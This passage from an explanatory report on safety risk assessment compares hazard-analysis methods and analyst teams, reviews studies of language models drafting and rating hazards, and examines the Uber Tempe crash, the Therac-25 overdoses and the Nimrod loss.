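To estimate how many hazards both companies missed, Caseley and colleagues borrowed a method from biology called capture-recapture. Suppose a biologist catches 40 fish in a pond, tags them and puts them back. A second catch of 41 fish includes 35 with tags, or about 85 per cent. If the second catch is typical of the pond, the 40 tagged fish are about 85 per cent of all the fish, which gives a total of:

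N = (40 × 41) / 35 ≈ 47

By this estimate, the companies found about 85 and 88 per cent of the hazards, and only about one escaped them both.

The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every hazard was equally easy to find. Caseley and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be biased if some hazards are easier to find than others, and the bias can be large. Suppose the equipment had 100 hazards, 35 obvious to any competent engineer and 65 obscure. If one company found five of the obscure hazards and the other found six, the chance that they had none of these in common is about 60 per cent. In that case, the lists would again have 40 and 41 entries with 35 in common, and the estimate would again be 47, but each company would have found only about 40 per cent of the hazards. The figure of 85 per cent is therefore probably too high.

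A different auditor had compared the logs halfway through the project, with a much weaker result:

| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by company 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by company 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Estimated total | about 68 | about 47 |
| Share found by each company | 67% and 49% | 85% and 88% |

The analyses may well have improved in between. But some of the change could come from the auditors, because matching hazards takes judgement. For example, one company wrote "human error" where the other separately listed stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate manuals.

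The companies agreed less about severity. They gave the same rating to 23 of the 35 shared hazards, or 66 per cent. For seven hazards the ratings were one category apart, for three they were two apart, and for the remaining two one company chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. Still, a difference of one category can determine whether a team must reduce a risk or may accept it.

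Both companies had trained analysts and a formal method, so the comparison can't show whether either of these helped. Researchers need a group without trained analysts or a formal method to test that.

### A method against no method

Researchers at Poznan University of Technology in Poland ran two experiments of this kind. They adapted HAZOP to use cases, which are step-by-step descriptions of how people use a piece of software. Reviewers had an hour to go through a specification with 33 use cases and think of events that could interrupt a step, such as a customer paying with an expired card. The researchers randomly assigned some reviewers to apply guide words to each step and let the others work however they liked. One experiment had 18 students and the other had 82 software professionals, though the researchers discarded 18 of the professionals' results as incomplete.

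In both experiments, reviewers with guide words found a larger share of the possible events in the steps they covered. The differences were statistically significant, but the difference among professionals was only about half a standard deviation. The group averages were all low, ranging from 15 per cent for professionals without guide words to 26 per cent for students with them. Even these averages overstate how well the reviewers did, because the researchers' list of possible events included only those that at least one participant had thought of.

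The guide words also made reviewers 1.7 to 2.5 times slower. Since the researchers scored people only on the steps they reached, the reviewers without guide words probably found at least as many events in total during the hour. Guide words should therefore help a team that has time to finish, but a team that would otherwise have to stop halfway may do better with a quick look at the whole system.

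The guide word "no" led to about 48 per cent of the useful events, and "as well as" led to less than 1 per cent. The experiments used ordinary business software, which rarely invents things, so analysts had little to find with "as well as". An AI team still has reason to use it, because it prompts analysts to consider errors such as a clinical note that lists a drug nobody mentioned.

Most of the events, such as a rejected card, were also harmless. The experiments are good evidence that guide words help people notice cases they would otherwise overlook. Guide words seem likely to help people notice hazards too, but the researchers did not test this.

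### One method against another

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA using 21 students in three groups of seven. Each group used all three techniques, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system). The students had two hours of training in each technique and up to two hours to apply it. Their task was to write software safety requirements, which are rules the software must follow to avoid causing an accident.

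| Average result | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all the requirements reported | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the different types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |

STPA took the longest, but the students produced about 10 per cent more requirements per minute with it than with FMEA. The differences between all three techniques in the number of requirements were statistically significant.

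The top row is less informative than it looks. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call it recall, which normally means the share of all relevant items that were found. But the three averages add up to 100 per cent, so the researchers seem to have divided each technique's count by the combined count for all three. A technique could score well by producing many minor requirements. The comparison also disadvantages fault trees, since each one covers only one known accident. The 21 students worked in groups, so there were only three final reports for each technique.

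Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, point out that earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA usually came from people who had helped to develop STPA. They compared the two methods on a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't react. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. They count 13 as shared, but two of the STPA hazards each match two FMEA hazards, so only 11 of the 22 STPA hazards have a match.

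FMEA also found eight hazards that STPA missed. This is a counterexample to Leveson and Thomas's statement that, in every evaluation, STPA found everything the older methods did. Both methods found many software errors, which some supporters of STPA had said FMEA could not identify. STPA did describe the possible causes of each hazard in more detail.

In this comparison, one researcher applied STPA and one co-author, who works as an industry consultant, applied FMEA, so the lists may differ because of the methods or because of the people. Separating these effects requires knowing how much two people's analyses differ when they use the same method.

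### Repeated analyses in hospitals

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) studied two teams from different hospitals in the same NHS trust. Each team used FMEA to examine how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. According to *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014), the teams described the process in similar ways, but even with the same method they found few of the same failures and rated the severity of those differently.

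Shebl and colleagues then compared the teams' findings with three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident, which neither team had listed. A consultant who later reviewed the results noticed that the teams had also left out allergy checks. Caseley and colleagues cite a somewhat better figure from a 1985 study by Suokas, in which HAZOP identified 71 per cent of the hazards that appeared in accident reports.

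The teams' scores for probability and severity did not correlate significantly with those in the incident reports. The teams generally expected failures to be more frequent and more serious than those reported. They may have overestimated the risks, but staff don't report every incident, and they rate the harm that happened rather than the harm that could have happened. With only 13 incidents to compare, it is hard to tell.

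FMEA teams often decide which failures to deal with first by multiplying scores for severity, probability and detectability, which can magnify small disagreements. A failure that scores 3 for severity and 8 for each of the others has a product of 192, but if another analyst rates its severity as 4, the product rises to 256. A failure that scores 8 for severity, 3 for probability and 8 for detectability also has a product of 192, but raising its severity by one point brings it only to 216, so the same disagreement moves the first failure much further up the list.

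Potts and colleagues compared a what-if workshop with an FMEA adapted for healthcare, at a service for patients taking the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups of five staff took part, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. None had used such methods before, but the same experienced facilitators led both groups. The what-if group identified 61 risks in two hours, and the FMEA group identified 72 in six hours, including time spent on scoring.

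Fewer than half of the risks on either list had even a partial match on the other. None of the FMEA group's 12 highest-rated risks, which included recording an incorrect dose, had a full match. Potts and colleagues used capture-recapture, counting each partial match as half, to estimate that there were about 190 risks in total. If so, each group found only about a third of them.

Both groups also largely overlooked poor communication with GPs and other services, which earlier investigations had identified as a serious problem. Potts and colleagues attribute this to the service description both groups worked from, which covered only steps the service itself controlled. Similarly, if an AI provider's description of the note-drafting tool stops at the signed note, the team may never consider the hospital doctor who reads it later.

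Analysts can disagree for valid reasons. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* found that staff at two radiotherapy centres ranked the same failures differently, often because the centres worked differently. Rankings also varied between professions. A team that reports only an average score hides these differences, which may be the most useful part of the exercise.

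The hospital results support using more than one method, as Potts and colleagues recommend, but this is uncommon. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, and 49 of them used a single method, usually FMEA.

### Does training help?

Most of these experiments gave everyone similar training, or chose people with similar experience, so they can't show what training adds. The overlap between lists offers a hint:

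| Comparison | Analysts | Lists | Shared | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military equipment | Safety engineers, over several months of design work | 40 and 41 | 35 | 47 |
| Collision avoidance | One researcher and one consultant | 22 and 21 | 13 | 36 |
| Warfarin service | Health staff new to the methods, in one day | 61 and 72 | about 23 | 190 |

The estimate for collision avoidance applies the same formula to the figures from Sulaman and colleagues. The safety engineers' findings overlapped the most. Their training could explain this, but so could having far more time or using a single method, since the health staff used two.

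The evidence on whether experience helps is mixed. Caseley and colleagues report that in one of the cases Suokas studied, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. In the Polish experiments, the students were more accurate than the professionals, who averaged six years' experience. The researchers suspect this was because the students had recently studied use cases. If so, a recent course may help more than years of general practice, but the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the two experiments also differed in language and setting.

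In *An Experimental Comparison of System Diagrams and Textual Use Cases*, Stålhane and Sindre (2014) asked people without expertise in finding hazards to look for them in a simple control system, using either diagrams or written use cases. Diagrams were better for finding hazards in peripheral equipment, while written use cases were as good or better for all other hazards. Stålhane and Sindre conclude that the way information is presented can affect which hazards analysts notice. For the note-drafting tool, a diagram might prompt a team to consider a faulty microphone, while a written account of an appointment might remind them that a patient could mention a symptom on the way out.

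This suggests that a trained workshop leader could help by making sure the team looks at the system in several ways. But the experiment studied non-experts, so it doesn't show how much better professionals would have done. None of these experiments tested training directly by giving trained and untrained people the same system and method.

### Does independence help?

The evidence covers analysts who are independent of each other, not analysts who are independent of the designers. When two teams work separately, the second usually adds hazards that the first did not list. In the defence project, the second company's list added six hazards to the first company's 40. At the warfarin service, the FMEA group added 42 risks that had no match on the what-if list. These results support doing the analysis twice, and the Ministry of Defence used the two analyses to tell the winning company about some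 of its potential omissions.

These studies don't show that outsiders find more hazards than designers. The defence analysts worked for the companies that were designing the equipment, and the participants at the warfarin service ran it or developed its software. Two teams of designers might add as much to each other's lists as outsiders would.

An experiment with students could also easily miss the other benefit of independence, protection from pressure, because students have no release date to meet.

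### Hardly any tests on learned systems

Almost none of this research concerned systems that learn from data. The exceptions applied FMEA and STPA to text-to-image models, and SHARD and STPA to the breast-screening robot. They are weak comparisons because they had no group working without a formal method.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, a version the paper introduces, on a learned system. DeepSTPA also covers how developers build the model and describes in more detail what the model does in use. Ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards, while DeepSTPA gave a fuller list of hazards, causes and remedies but took longer. The same researchers designed DeepSTPA and carried out the comparison. As they acknowledge, the result is unsurprising, because a more detailed description gives analysts more places to look. The comparison doesn't show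 whether another team would get the same benefit.

There seems to be no published experiment in which trained assessors and AI developers look for hazards in the same system. For the note-drafting tool, a good one would use four kinds of team:

| | No set method | HAZOP |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers without risk training** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Trained assessors** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of the method, and comparing the rows would show the difference between assessors and developers. The row comparison would not separate the effect of training from that of professional background, so the researchers would ideally add developers who had taken a risk-management course. To test the effect of independence, they would have some developers analyse a tool they had built themselves and others analyse somebody else's. The people matching the hazard lists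 should not know which team wrote each list, and they should check the lists against incidents after release.

Such an experiment would be expensive. Suppose the share of hazards found typically varies by 10 percentage points (one standard deviation) between similar teams, and training raises it by 10 points. A standard rule of thumb for the number of teams needed in each group, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, is:

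n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² = 16 × (10/10)² = 16

With five people in a team, comparing just two groups would take 160 people. If training raised the share by only 5 points, it would take 640. The need for so many people helps explain why researchers use students and small samples.

A company could run a cheaper trial. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends an STPA pilot in which one or two people do the analysis and the company compares the results with what its current techniques have found. The paper estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks. The trial would show whether the extra analysis had found anything new and worth fixing. But if developers had applied the current techniques and a safety engineer had done the STPA, the company still wouldn't know whether any new findings came from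 the method, the engineer's training or simply a second look.

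## Can language models do the assessment?

A hazard analysis can take trained people hours or days, while a language model can produce a long list of hazards in minutes for a few dollars. Developers have therefore started using models for parts of the work. In the tests so far, models have been fairly good at suggesting hazards and poor at rating them. Hardly anyone has tested how a model's draft affects the person who reviews it.

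### A proposal for teams without a safety engineer

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) proposes that developers with little safety training carry out STPA with a language model's help. At each stage, the model makes suggestions and people choose among them. The paper demonstrates this on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

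| Stage | What the analysis produced | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| People and groups with a stake in the system | 20, from hikers to local businesses | Which ones to analyse |
| Losses | 145, such as inaccurate information | Which are severe enough to pursue |
| Hazards | 1,159, merged into 50 | How finely to distinguish them |
| Controls | 10 to 15 possible designs for each hazard | Which are relevant and worth the cost |
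| Unsafe commands and their causes | Ways a command could go wrong, from a checklist | Whether to change the controls |

The model went through all 145 losses in a few minutes for less than two dollars. The researchers say they would not otherwise have anticipated the chatbot recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions. The last stage also exposed a weakness in their design. They had added a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot, but nothing ensured that anyone looked at it.

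With 10 to 15 designs for each of 50 hazards, a team would have to judge 500 to 750 suggestions. Hong and colleagues followed up three hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of a dashboard, and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They did not follow up the hazard of recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which could kill a hiker. They were only illustrating the method, but a developer without safety training could easily make the same choice in a real assessment. Hong and colleagues warn that such developers may do a more superficial analysis or rely too much on the model. They did not compare the results with a trained analyst's.

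### Can models find what experts missed?

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' output with experts' earlier analyses of software that plans radiotherapy. The experts had done two FMEAs, one of which listed 290 possible failures. Members of the research team each questioned one of four models (ChatGPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, phi4-reasoning-14B and OpenAI's oss-120B) in their own way. The models produced 190 possible failures. The team discarded 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that the earlier analyses had not listed.

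Experts rated three of the 79 as high risk, and all three involved unclear responsibility. In the top one, users skip their own checks because they assume the software or a colleague has already done them. Two groups of users in South Africa agreed that this could happen, though they thought their local safeguards made it less likely.

The results may not be due entirely to the models. The people questioning them had at least three years' experience with the software, and no group did a second review without a model. The top failure also resembles one in an earlier FMEA, but the researchers count it as new because they attribute it to a different cause.

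The models' ratings were much less useful. Their average severity score was 7.3 out of 10, compared with 4.1 for the experts. The product of severity, probability and detectability averaged 110 for the models and 36 for the experts. Some of this gap arose because the team kept the higher score when two models suggested the same failure.

A model's list can also resemble an expert's and still be mostly wrong. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini. Their worksheets scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. Similarity is a poor measure of validity here because "the valve sticks open" and "the valve sticks closed" differ by one word but may have opposite consequences.

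### SAFARI

The most detailed evidence on rating comes from SAFARI, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues built from 3,000 car-industry assessments by certified safety engineers. In every case, the car produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and other road users vary.

The model's first task is to describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. Its second is to rate exposure, severity and controllability, which determine the integrity level, and to write a safety goal and an estimate of how long the car can tolerate the fault. The reference answers are the engineers' own after the review described earlier, in which agreement was about 90 per cent.

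Wu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,000 of the cases: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, two sizes of Qwen3.5, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. Another model, Qwen3.6-Max, graded the written descriptions against the references, and its grades correlated strongly with engineers' grades on a sample of 180. The researchers scored the ratings with macro-F1, which gives rare ratings as much weight as common ones, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common rating. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

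| Part of the assessment | Best score by any model |
|---|---|
| Naming the people at risk | 1.000 |
| Describing how the malfunction leads to the event | 0.200 |
| Rating severity | 0.514 |
| Rating exposure | 0.318 |
| Rating controllability | 0.216 |
| Integrity level | 0.261 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models describe hazards better than they rate them. That is clearly true of naming the people at risk, but 0.2 is a poor score for describing the chain of events. The grading may be a little harsh. In one example, the model lost marks for not mentioning that the road ran downhill, although the scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope. But it also left out that the car in front was 33 metres away, which it had been given and which affects how much time the driver has to brake.

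Controllability caused many of the rating errors. In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h as a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers judged this simple to control, which gave level B. The model gave the same exposure and severity ratings but judged the situation difficult or impossible to control, which gave level D.

That error was cautious, but many others were not. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, the models wrongly assigned no integrity level to 41.0 per cent of level A to C cases, up from 14.9 per cent. One Qwen model prompted this way still reached the study's highest accuracy, 53 per cent. Cases with no integrity level are common in the data, so a model that favours that answer can improve its accuracy while underrating dangerous cases.

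No engineer took the test from scratch, so there is no human score to compare with these. An engineer's score would probably be well below 1, since the two companies in the British defence study gave the same severity to only 66 per cent of their shared hazards. The researchers also wrote a few simple rules, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is present, and these provide a more informative comparison. For controllability, the rules beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

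OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Google has released Gemini 4, and either might do much better. The benchmark also covers only one malfunction, and the models saw only three worked examples per case. Still, the weakness has lasted through several generations of models. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams) found that ChatGPT 3.5 was adequate at thinking of hazards but struggled with numerical risk, according to a summary in *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026).

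### The competence shadow

A team could let the model write a draft and have a trained engineer correct it. Siddique argues that this can leave the team with a worse analysis than the engineer would have produced alone, because the draft narrows what the engineer considers. Siddique calls this the competence shadow and describes four causes, each with an assumed effect on the engineer's ability to find hazards that the draft missed:

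| Cause | Share of ability that remains |
|---|---|
| The draft's categories make other kinds of hazard harder to think of | 0.8 |
| The engineer spends most of the time checking the draft instead of searching | 0.3 |
| The engineer drops some ideas because the model didn't have them | 0.7 |
| Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes | 0.6 |

Multiplied together, these leave about 10 per cent. Suppose there are 100 hazards, of which the engineer alone would find 85 and the model finds 65. The share that the two find together is:

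Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85) ≈ 0.68

The engineer adds only 3 of the 35 hazards missing from the draft, and the team ends up with 68 instead of 85. To match the earlier 85, the engineer would have to add 20 of the 35.

Siddique states that the four values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The second value matters most, and it assumes that an engineer with 30 per cent of the time finds 30 per cent of the hazards. Engineers probably find the obvious hazards first, so the real loss may be smaller. But the conclusion also holds for less extreme values. With these figures, the draft does harm unless the engineer keeps about two thirds of their normal ability to find the hazards it missed.

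The model's quality also matters, although Siddique attributes the outcome entirely to how people use it. If the draft contained 80 of the 100 hazards, the engineer would need to add only five. Siddique says the break-even point is a draft with 74 per cent of the hazards, but the paper's formula gives about 84 per cent.

Siddique compares three other ways of working. The formula gives 90 per cent if the engineer analyses the system first and then asks the model for gaps, 88 per cent if people and the model work separately and pool their lists, and 84 per cent if the model only does formatting and similar chores. The 88 per cent is not a fair comparison, because it assumes three engineers where the draft had one reviewer. With one engineer, the formula gives 84 per cent for separate work, less than the engineer's own 85. This makes no sense, because pooling two lists cannot remove anything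 from either. The formula allows for blind spots that people and models share, but the engineer's 85 per cent does not.

Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues for using imperfect AI as a second check. If a person spots 80 per cent of the hazards in a laboratory, an AI spots 70 per cent, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent of the hazards. These figures are illustrative too, and Radpour accepts that the benefit shrinks if people defer to the AI. The two arguments are compatible because Radpour's calculation applies when the person keeps searching, and Siddique's applies when the person has largely stopped.

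No one has tested Siddique's theory with safety engineers. The closest experiment is in software design, reported in *The impact of LLM-generated models on novice domain modelers* (2026). In it, 127 students listed the main concepts a program would need, some starting from a language model's draft. Those with a draft kept 67 per cent of its incorrect concepts, which suggests that they relied on it heavily. But on simple projects, their lists were more complete than those of students who had no draft. Novices may benefit from a draft that would hinder an expert, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the theory.

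### Does a complete table mean a complete list?

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out that a tool that uses a language model for STPA can itself be dangerous, for instance if it cites a safety standard that doesn't exist. They applied STPA to their own tool and derived rules for it, such as recording which model version wrote each analysis.

In their tool, the model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary software then creates four slots for every command in that structure, one for each way a command can be unsafe. The model has to fill each slot or explain why the slot doesn't apply. The software adds a slot for a constraint against each unsafe command, checks the wording, and holds back the final report until someone fixes the errors or gives a written reason for overriding them.

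This prevents the model from skipping a row and ensures that every unsafe command gets a constraint. But the software can create slots only for commands in the control structure, which the model wrote without any such check. For example, the control structure given earlier for the note-drafting tool includes the clinician, the tool, the record and the patient, but not the provider, who can replace the language model. Every slot could be filled and every constraint linked, so no broken link would show that nobody had considered what happens if the provider releases a new version before testing it.

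A slot can also be filled without any analysis. When DeepSeek-V3's answers for eight slots were cut short, the tool marked those slots "not applicable" and logged the problem.

Tetteh and colleagues used five models to assess an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe commands per system and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 in between. The software built the links the same way each time, so the links can't show whether GPT-4o missed many problems or Claude Sonnet 4 split the same problems more finely. Longer lists aren't necessarily better. When the researchers gave the tool a wordier description of one system, with no new components, the number of unsafe commands rose from 48 to 80.

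Tetteh and colleagues also had models analyse the tool itself. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together mentioned all eight of the rules on matters such as record-keeping, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini mentioned three. The rules were in the models' instructions and the researchers detected them by keyword, so this is weak evidence that the models worked the rules out. Without those instructions, the two GPT models mentioned six. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, which may be more thorough, but even with a better model, complete links would not prove that the list is complete. No safety engineer scored any of the analyses, and the researchers say that the tool can still miss hazards.

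### What could the provider hand over?

On this evidence, the provider of the note-drafting tool could use a model to suggest extra hazards and controls, work through every guide word, and draft entries for the hazard log. Ordinary software can check that each hazard has a control and each control has evidence. The team should hold its own workshop before anyone sees the model's list. This takes little effort and, if Siddique is right, avoids most of the competence shadow. Somebody who knows general practice then has to discard the model's bad suggestions.

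The provider should not rely on a model's ratings without evidence that it can rate this kind of risk. None of the studies tested whether a model can tell when a list of hazards is complete enough or judge the evidence that a control works. A model could write the plan for a planted-error test, but the provider would still need clinicians to take the test. The provider can't use a benchmark to decide who should accept the residual risk, because that depends on who has the authority to accept it and will be accountable for the result.

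Researchers could measure the competence shadow directly. They could take a system with a long record of incidents and prepare a model's draft assessment that omits some of the hazards that led to them. Half of the trained assessors would start from this draft and half from nothing, and both halves would have the same amount of time. The researchers would then count the omitted hazards each half found.

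## What happens when the assessment is missing or only on paper?

Experiments have not yet shown how much trained assessors and formal methods reduce harm, so people who argue for them often point to accidents. In some of the best-documented cases, the company had no proper risk assessment, and in others it had one but the fatal danger remained.

### Uber's test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was there to take over in an emergency, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

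The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined Uber's self-driving group in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The group had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. Nobody had the sole job of assessing the risks of testing on public roads. That duty fell to the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management.

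The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber knew that people did this, since its operators met such pedestrians on the road and trained for them on a closed course with motorised dummies. A hazard log with a control for each cause would probably have exposed that the training covered this hazard but the software design didn't.

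Uber had also removed or weakened several safeguards, for reasons that made some sense individually:

| Safeguard | What Uber did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Volvo's own emergency braking | Switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands |
| Emergency braking by Uber's software | Delayed hard braking for a second, and ruled it out if it could no longer prevent the crash | The delay gave false alarms time to clear and the operator time to take over |
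| A second person in the car | Removed about five months before the crash | A new tablet made it easier to record events, and Uber could run more cars |

Each of these decisions made safety depend more on the remaining operator. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber should have recognized from this that operators were an unreliable last safeguard.

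The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures as a contributing factor, along with the company's poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. It also mentions the pedestrian's drug use and crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

There is good evidence that the missing safeguards mattered. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking or steering. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk across the road, and its emergency braking prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result. But when a British research centre tested the same model of car on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the car also either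 avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

It is harder to show that a safety manager would have kept those safeguards. Uber's later changes offer some support. The company set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager and put a second person back in the car. It also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on, which shows that the interference could be fixed. But a company is unusually willing to fix such problems just after it has caused a death, and a safety manager in 2017 might have lost the argument.

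### The Therac-25's fault tree

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by AECL, a Canadian state-owned company. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died. Later estimates of the doses two of the patients received ranged from 13,000 to 20,000 rads, while a typical single treatment is about 200 rads.

AECL had assessed the Therac-25's safety in March 1983 with a fault tree, whose assumptions Leveson and Turner (1993) describe in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any that remained out of the analysis. The fault tree included computer failures, but only those caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise.

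This omission was remarkable because AECL relied on the software for much of the machine's safety. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the machine was set up wrongly. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25. The Therac-20 turned out to have one of the same software errors, but its interlocks had prevented any injuries.

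AECL's fault tree gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. By the rule of three, AECL would have needed 300 billion error-free trials to support the first number by testing. Its quality assurance manager told users that the software had undergone 2,700 hours of testing, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 error-free hours would only have supported a rate below about one error in 900 hours.

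The tiny probabilities may have been reasonable for random hardware faults, but those were not the main danger. Some of the overdoses happened only when the operator pressed a key within a very short interval, so a machine could run for thousands of hours before the error appeared. The probability of such systematic faults is hard to estimate, and AECL excluded them from its assessment.

AECL also gave hospitals a misleading number after the accidents began. When a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, received an overdose in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a small switch, redesigned the mechanism, and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. In December, a machine with the new mechanism overdosed a patient in Yakima, Washington. When the hospital reported its suspicions, AECL replied that an overdose was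 impossible. Within two months, the machine in Tyler, Texas, had overdosed two more patients.

Clinic staff had little reason to doubt the maker. One operator testified that her instructors had described so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. The machine also stopped so often for harmless reasons that operators routinely pressed a key to continue. In Hamilton, the operator did this repeatedly while the display showed that the patient had received no dose.

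AECL assessed the Therac-25 again after the accidents. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, describes a second round of fault trees, along with an FMEA and an outside consultant's inspection of the code. This time the analysts assumed that software would fail once every 10,000 hours. In the FMEA, they did not count on other software to stop a problem that a software fault had started. The inspection could not give them much confidence in two of the most critical functions, so they called for interlocks independent of the computer.

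Leveson and Turner object to using one failure rate for every kind of software error, and the practice is hard to defend. But the second analysis used the same basic method as the first, and it led to physical protection. A draft of it also identified four hazardous subsystems that AECL's existing plan of corrections did not cover. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because by then AECL had six accidents to learn from and regulators in two countries demanding changes. Still, it suggests that the main problem in 1983 was what AECL left out of the fault tree.

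### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression.

The aircraft had a safety case that was less than two years old. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team produced it, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the official review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

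In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) looks back on the 2009 Nimrod review, which he led. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation, when forty per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, still lacked proper mitigation or closure. An official with no knowledge of aircraft could have counted those risks and asked why the work was supposedly complete.

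The review blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A long record is some evidence of safety, but this one came largely from younger aircraft that flew less intensively, and it included fuel leaks that had become too familiar to alarm anyone.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen an aircraft wrote long documents about it and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but not whether the argument was sound. Those writing the safety cases set out to argue that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for reasons it might not be. Haddon-Cave also warns that elaborate diagrams of safety arguments, some of them yards long, can make a weak argument look convincing. An earlier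 public inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard many of the same complaints.

The review recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that writers would not start by assuming safety. It also recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, and give a major role to the people who operate and maintain the equipment. This seems sensible, but maintenance staff who are used to leaks may not report them as a hazard, which is one reason to combine their knowledge with a structured method such as HAZOP.

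The Nimrod also shows how little formal independence can achieve. Its safety case had an independent adviser and still passed with two fifths of its risks unresolved. For the note-drafting tool, a practice should ask what the outside reviewer examined and what changed as a result. If nothing changed, the assessment may have been excellent, but the practice should check a few entries itself.

### How often do English hospitals have the documents?

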